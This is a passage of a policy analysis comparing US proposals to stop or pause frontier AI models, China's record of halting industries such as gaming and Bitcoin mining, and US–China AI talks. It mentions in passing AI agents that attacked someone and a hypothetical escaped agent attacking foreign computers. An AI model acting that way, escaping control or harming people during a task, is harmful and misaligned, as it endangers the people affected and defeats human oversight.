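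The rivals could continue, because each order must name a developer and its models. The secretary could issue separate orders against them, perhaps using some of the same evidence. But the bill requires the secretary to publish only final orders, so for 45 days the rivals might not know why a competitor had stopped. The bill also does not provide for government supervision of agreements among developers, so it would give them no implied immunity for a joint slowdown.

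The bill's definitions may also leave a gap. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and used or offered in commerce. A company partway through its first training run could argue that its model did not yet qualify. A court might disagree, since the bill expressly covers development, but clearer wording would avoid the dispute. Officials could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as training became more efficient.

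The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use the Defense Production Act or June's export controls for this purpose, though they could still cite another reason, such as espionage.

### A pause before the rules exist

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

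The pause would stop all training of advanced models, so both companies with runs under way would have to halt them regardless of their test results. Once it ended, companies would submit plans before starting development. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, which include the capacity to help design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban would cover all three companies' models if they had the ability that the test revealed. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

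The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the department could hire staff and write its rules. A president could end the pause early by approving weak rules, or extend it by delaying the rules.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the permanent ban covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That might include models already on sale. Another precursor trait is the ability to deceive people, which current models arguably have.

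In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna had already planned a temporary version. Such a ban would depend on how companies build a model rather than what the model can do, so the virus test would not trigger it. It would be hard to decide how much help from AI counts as recursive self-improvement, since a ban on all of it would stop most frontier development.

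| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Speed | Appeal | What stops after the virus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House controls of June | The administration | No published standard | Days | Very limited | Release of the tested model |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body and its federal overseer | Its own tests | Depends on its rules | Probably the overseer, then a court | Possibly all similar models, including those in training |
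| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge | Proof of imminent risk | After a court case | A higher court | Release or use, with a separate case for each company |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Immediate if urgent | A hearing, then a court | Training, release and internal use, with a separate order for each company |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a new department | None for the first pause | On enactment | Probably the courts | All advanced development during the pause |

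### The dispute over regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation that serves their own interests. For example, the board that regulated US airlines admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978. An AI standards body would invite the same suspicion, since the leading companies would pay for it and supply many of its experts. They could choose tests that their own models passed easily and newcomers could not afford.

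The FRONTIER Act limits expensive duties to the largest companies. It requires continuous assessment by a licensed auditor only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller developers would avoid that cost, but an emergency order could still stop their models.

Companies can also capture their auditors. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". An evaluator that worked for all five American frontier developers might lose a fifth of its income by offending one. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors and revoke the licences of those that missed serious problems, but companies would still choose and pay them. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by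 assigning the auditors and paying them from a fee on developers.

Public agencies have similar problems. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, which later crashed twice, killing 346 people. An AI agency would probably depend even more on company experts at first. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would run the new system.

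Anthropic also has reason to worry about political favouritism. Within five months, the government threatened it over military use of Claude and then blocked its models without fully explaining why. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks the draft shows that the company fears rules aimed at itself more than a government unable to restrain everyone. Both dangers are real. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop a disfavoured company for 45 days on a preliminary determination, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security but without needing that official's agreement. Requiring a judge to review the evidence within about 10 days would limit this abuse without delaying an urgent order.

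### Late triggers and a lost lead

Requiring that a catastrophe be imminent protects companies from speculative orders, but it could make an order come too late. A 1 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, yet a judge might not call the danger imminent if it would arise only after someone stole the model next year. The FRONTIER Act's definition, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", could be read the same way. A law could instead allow a short stop on the basis of a failed test alone and require evidence of actual danger only to extend it, though companies would then lose some weeks to false alarms.

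Deadlines can also weaken a power to stop a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another testing plan because developers could release a model if the government's evaluators did not finish in time. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default. The FRONTIER Act's orders do not depend on such a deadline, but much of the evidence for them would come from auditors, who might not start for 18 months even if everything went to schedule. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire an auditor.

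The most common objection is that stopping a model would make the United States lose its lead. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The objection is weak if only one model is stopped, because the other American developers would keep working. The company that stopped could easily lose its own lead in 135 days, so it would have a strong incentive to fight the order. Stopping every similar model would be fairer to that company and reduce the danger more, but it would also give Chinese developers more time to catch up.

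The concern that China might continue development applies most to the Sanders–Casar bill, because its pause would cover the whole American industry. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but neither would guarantee that China stopped. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

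### After the midterms

All the bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they pass first, which seems unlikely. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by September 17, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

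When Democrats take over the House, Greg Casar will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries (Birenbaum, 2026, *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*). That gives him a good chance of getting hearings on recursive self-improvement, but not of enacting a ban, because a ban would need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump could veto it.

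An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act has better prospects because members of both parties already support it, though the new majority may still want changes. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the broader June draft within hours of its release. Trump's position is also less fixed than his speeches suggest, since his administration blocked models in June when their abilities alarmed it.

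Another accident could change the politics quickly. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, House members had a separate bill ready that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

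## China's record of halting industries

The bills before Congress would give American officials powers that Chinese officials mostly already have. Chinese regulators can suspend a product or close an industry without a new statute, and companies rarely fight them in court. It therefore seems plausible that a centralized state could pause AI more easily than competing private firms could, but four Chinese attempts to stop or slow an activity had very different results.

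### An exam and two licensing freezes

China's university entrance exam began on June 7, 2025, with 13.35 million students registered. During exam hours, several leading chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi, stopped answering questions about photographs, so students with smuggled phones could not photograph an exam question and ask for the answer. Doubao users got a message that the feature was off to keep the exam fair. The companies did not publicly announce the suspension, and it is unclear whether officials ordered it or the companies guessed what officials wanted.

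This is the closest China has come to a coordinated pause in AI, because competing developers all held back the same ability at the same time. But each company lost only a few hours' use of one feature while its researchers kept working, and any user could check in seconds whether a rival was cheating. The same companies might behave differently if they had to stop training for six months.

The government has held back much more valuable products in the video game industry. A publisher needs a licence before it can charge for a game in China. Officials issued none between late March and December 2018, while the Communist Party's propaganda department was taking over the licensing. They stopped again from July 22, 2021, to April 11, 2022, during a campaign against excessive gaming by children. The first list after that freeze contained 45 games. Officials approved only about 500 games in 2022,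 compared with about 1,400 in 2020.

Officials began both freezes on game approvals without publicly stating how long they would last or what would end them. Publishers found out when the usual lists of approved games failed to appear. This let officials start quickly, but companies could not plan, and Chinese media reported that about 14,000 small game-related firms closed in the second half of 2021. If a long AI pause were imposed the same way, developers would not know when they could resume.

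The freezes stopped studios from selling new games but not from developing them, much as a halt on AI releases would still allow AI development. Old games stayed on the market, and Tencent ran a mobile version of the shooting game *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds* for about a year without permission to charge players.

### Bitcoin mining goes underground

With its ban on cryptocurrency mining, China tried to stop the activity itself. Bitcoin miners compete to earn new coins by running specialised computers that use large amounts of electricity. On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown, and provinces began closing mines within weeks. Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines by June 20. In September, the central government banned new mines nationwide and ordered the remaining ones to shut.

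The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share of the computing power used for Bitcoin mining.

| Month | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Mining in China probably never fell to zero. The researchers locate miners by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise by connecting through another country. They suspected that some Chinese miners had kept working in secret and took fewer precautions once the first wave of enforcement had passed. Either way, about a fifth of the world's mining was taking place in China despite the ban.

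Many other miners moved abroad. The American share of mining rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August. Worldwide mining power roughly halved but recovered by the end of the year. China's ban therefore relocated mining much more than it reduced it.

AI training would be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can scatter them among small sites with cheap power. Chips that train a frontier model together need fast connections. But local officials might help a secret AI project, as some helped miners. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi, to life in prison for taking bribes and abusing his office to support a mining company.

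### Factories that Beijing could not slow

The Chinese government has had much more trouble getting makers of electric cars and solar materials to produce less. Chinese leaders use the word "involution" for competition in which companies keep expanding and cutting prices until hardly anyone makes money. The Communist Party's Politburo warned against it in July 2024. A year later, the country's car factories were running at about half capacity, and BYD, the largest maker of electric cars, had just cut some prices by up to 34 percent. President Xi Jinping then led a meeting that called for outdated factories to close.

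Local governments had reasons to resist. They keep part of the tax on what local factories produce, and their officials win promotion partly through growth and jobs. When the carmaker Nio was close to collapse in 2020, the city of Hefei arranged a 7 billion yuan investment, about $1 billion, and Nio moved its Chinese headquarters there. The consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 brands selling electric and hybrid cars in China in 2024 and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030. It also expected the weak brands to disappear slowly because local governments would support them.

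More than 30 Chinese solar companies signed a pact in December 2024 to limit production, but the glut continued. In 2025 the leading makers of polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, planned to buy about a third of the industry's capacity and close it. In January 2026, China's market regulator warned them not to agree on capacity, output or prices.

That warning matters for AI because China's Anti-Monopoly Law also forbids competitors to agree to limit output or the development of new technology. The law exempts some agreements that serve the public interest, such as those to save energy or provide disaster relief, but the companies have to prove that they qualify. Chinese AI developers that wanted to slow down together would therefore need official approval almost as much as American ones.

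The government could probably halt the release of AI models, since a few large companies make the best ones and users would notice any new release. Slowing the construction of data centres would be harder, because local governments already offer them subsidised electricity, much as they offered carmakers cheap land and loans. In July 2025, Xi complained that officials kept proposing the same projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked whether every province needed them.

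### Powers over AI developers

Chinese officials have five main ways to put pressure on an AI company:

- **Registration.** Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. They can suspend one that breaks the rules.
- **Licensing.** A company needs a licence to run a commercial online service, and large data centres must pass an energy review before construction.
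- **State finance.** The government set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI in January 2025, and state banks lend to the industry.
- **Travel limits.** According to press reports in early 2025, officials told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, and some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.
- **Export controls.** On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters.

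These powers are strongest over what reaches the public. The 2023 rules do not apply to research that a company keeps to itself, and the security assessment deals largely with political content. A developer can train a dangerous model without registering it, as long as it does not offer the model to people in China. Officials could order the company to stop, but they would first need to know about the training run.

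Financial pressure would also affect companies unevenly. Alibaba can pay for its models out of its shopping and cloud businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund. A young company that depends on state investors would have less choice.

The draft export controls mainly aim to keep technology in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' access to it through a website or app, and would exempt technology that developers have already published. A Chinese company could therefore keep improving its models under these controls, and nobody could recall models people had already downloaded. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.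 This would give officials a record of some advanced work, which might help in a later pause.

### The wish to stop

China's leaders stopped the games and the mining to protect children, save electricity and limit financial risk. They would need a similar reason to stop AI, and some of their statements suggest they have one while others suggest they don't.

Chinese leaders do talk about the dangers of AI. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work. An official governance framework published that September lists AI escaping human control as a risk. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said during a visit to Washington in September 2026 that the technology must develop under human control, taking a more measured tone than President Trump, who has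 repeatedly dismissed such fears.

The Chinese government, however, has pushed for AI to move faster. A cabinet plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. When the American chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry described this as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attribute the reaction partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. Singer thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That seems possible, since the American companies also became much more interested in slowing down after their agents attacked someone.

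Some of China's most respected computer scientists want limits on AI development. In October 2025, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Both men are influential but do not decide policy.

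Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently and expects AI to do this as well as he can within a year. In a blog post that spread widely in September 2026, he wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". The American staff who signed the July statement described similar competitive pressure. But *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) also quotes Liu's conclusion that advanced AI should be cheap and open to everyone, because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it that way. An engineer who thinks like this might see an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to keep control.

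### The "toughest dilemma"

Amodei's "toughest dilemma" is that American companies may need to slow down for safety while China continues. He thinks companies in democracies should slow down only as far as their lead allows. Otherwise, he argues, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even without an accident, those projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

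Others at the company and in the government share this concern. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told a House committee that the United States could manage the risks of powerful AI at home "but can't manage it in China". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

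Amodei's limit allows very little delay. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans stop, China catches up in six months. If they work at half speed, China takes a year to catch up, but the Americans have given up only six months of progress. However they spread out the slowdown, the total delay cannot exceed the lead. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, which is more than a lead of a few months allows.

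He therefore wants to widen the lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of its lead making its systems safe, while evenly matched countries would have no good options. A country can extend its lead by speeding up or by slowing its adversary, and he prefers export controls because they do the second. In September he also called for a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and for better security at the companies.

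In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down more than this without losing ground, because its main advantage is in compute, of which it has about nine times as much as China. A leading American laboratory may have 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates could make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, it could slow to about 53 percent of full speed and still keep pace. If a critical level of capability were two years away at full speed, this slowdown would delay it by almost two years, close to the top of Amodei's range.

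That result holds only if American laboratories really are that much faster. If they were, their lead should be growing quickly, yet Chinese models have stayed within months of them. Chinese developers probably make up some of the difference by distilling American models and copying published methods. If so, slower American progress would leave them less to copy and slow them somewhat too. Parrack also considers that China might pool its compute while American companies could not, and that export controls might fail. He argues, independently of the speed estimate, that a lead is worth little if spies can steal the model, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security.

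It is also unclear what a lead consists of. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination. Drones require factories, minerals and trained soldiers as well as software. An advantage would matter if, for instance, one side could attack infrastructure that the other could not defend. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could itself be dangerous, because Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

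Other critics think the argument makes cooperation less likely. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, complains that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China do not care about alignment. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), calls it unrealistic to label China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. Governments have often negotiated with adversaries they described in worse terms, so the language is probably a smaller obstacle than the terms offered.

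The argument that restricting AI companies would help China is much weaker against ordinary safety rules than against a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that the United States can have disclosure laws like California's while protecting its compute advantage and secrets. Companies also benefit when politicians treat any restriction as help for China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied data for training models, told Trump that America "must win the AI war".

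Officials in Beijing can likewise argue that the Americans would continue if China stopped. They could cite Trump's talk of winning superintelligence and OpenAI's continued releases.

### Slowing China without its consent

The United States may be able to slow Chinese developers without their agreement. American export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies have been renting those chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a US licence for advanced chips going into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

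The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If every Chinese developer slowed by half, American companies could halve their own speed and keep the same lead in capability. But Moonshot may depend on foreign data centres more than its rivals do, and a company affected by the rule has an interest in emphasising the harm.

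The rule differs from a pause because no safety test triggers or lifts it. A developer short of chips may cut back on testing before it cuts back on training. It also has more reason to smuggle chips and conceal their locations, which would make compliance with a later agreement harder to check.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using this kind of pressure for bargaining. They think China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI if it wants a mutual slowdown. The threat only works if the United States will hold back when China agrees. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", so China would face the same restrictions whether or not it slowed down. American negotiators would then have to offer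 something else, such as trade concessions or verified limits on their own companies.

### Talks between governments

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on small things. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi declared that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

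The channel could be useful if an escaped agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials could use it to explain that the attack was an accident. The channel does not limit what either country may train. No agreement on pace appears to have followed by early December. A narrow treaty may be easier to reach, since even Amodei thinks the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons.

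China's record under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gives some idea of how it might keep a promise to other countries. The treaty required China to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Scientists reported in 2018 that worldwide emissions had been rising for several years, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Once there was foreign evidence that Chinese factories were breaking the treaty, the government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Air monitoring from abroad cannot detect an AI training run, so an AI agreement would need inspectors or meters inside the data centres.

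Wider talks include both the United States and China but have mostly avoided the question of how fast AI should be developed. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit in 2023. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and emphasised sharing the technology with poorer countries.

Britain plans to try again when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI could soon start improving itself without human direction. The independent checks might eventually help to verify a slowdown, but the proposal does not limit how fast AI is developed.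 The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block such a limit.
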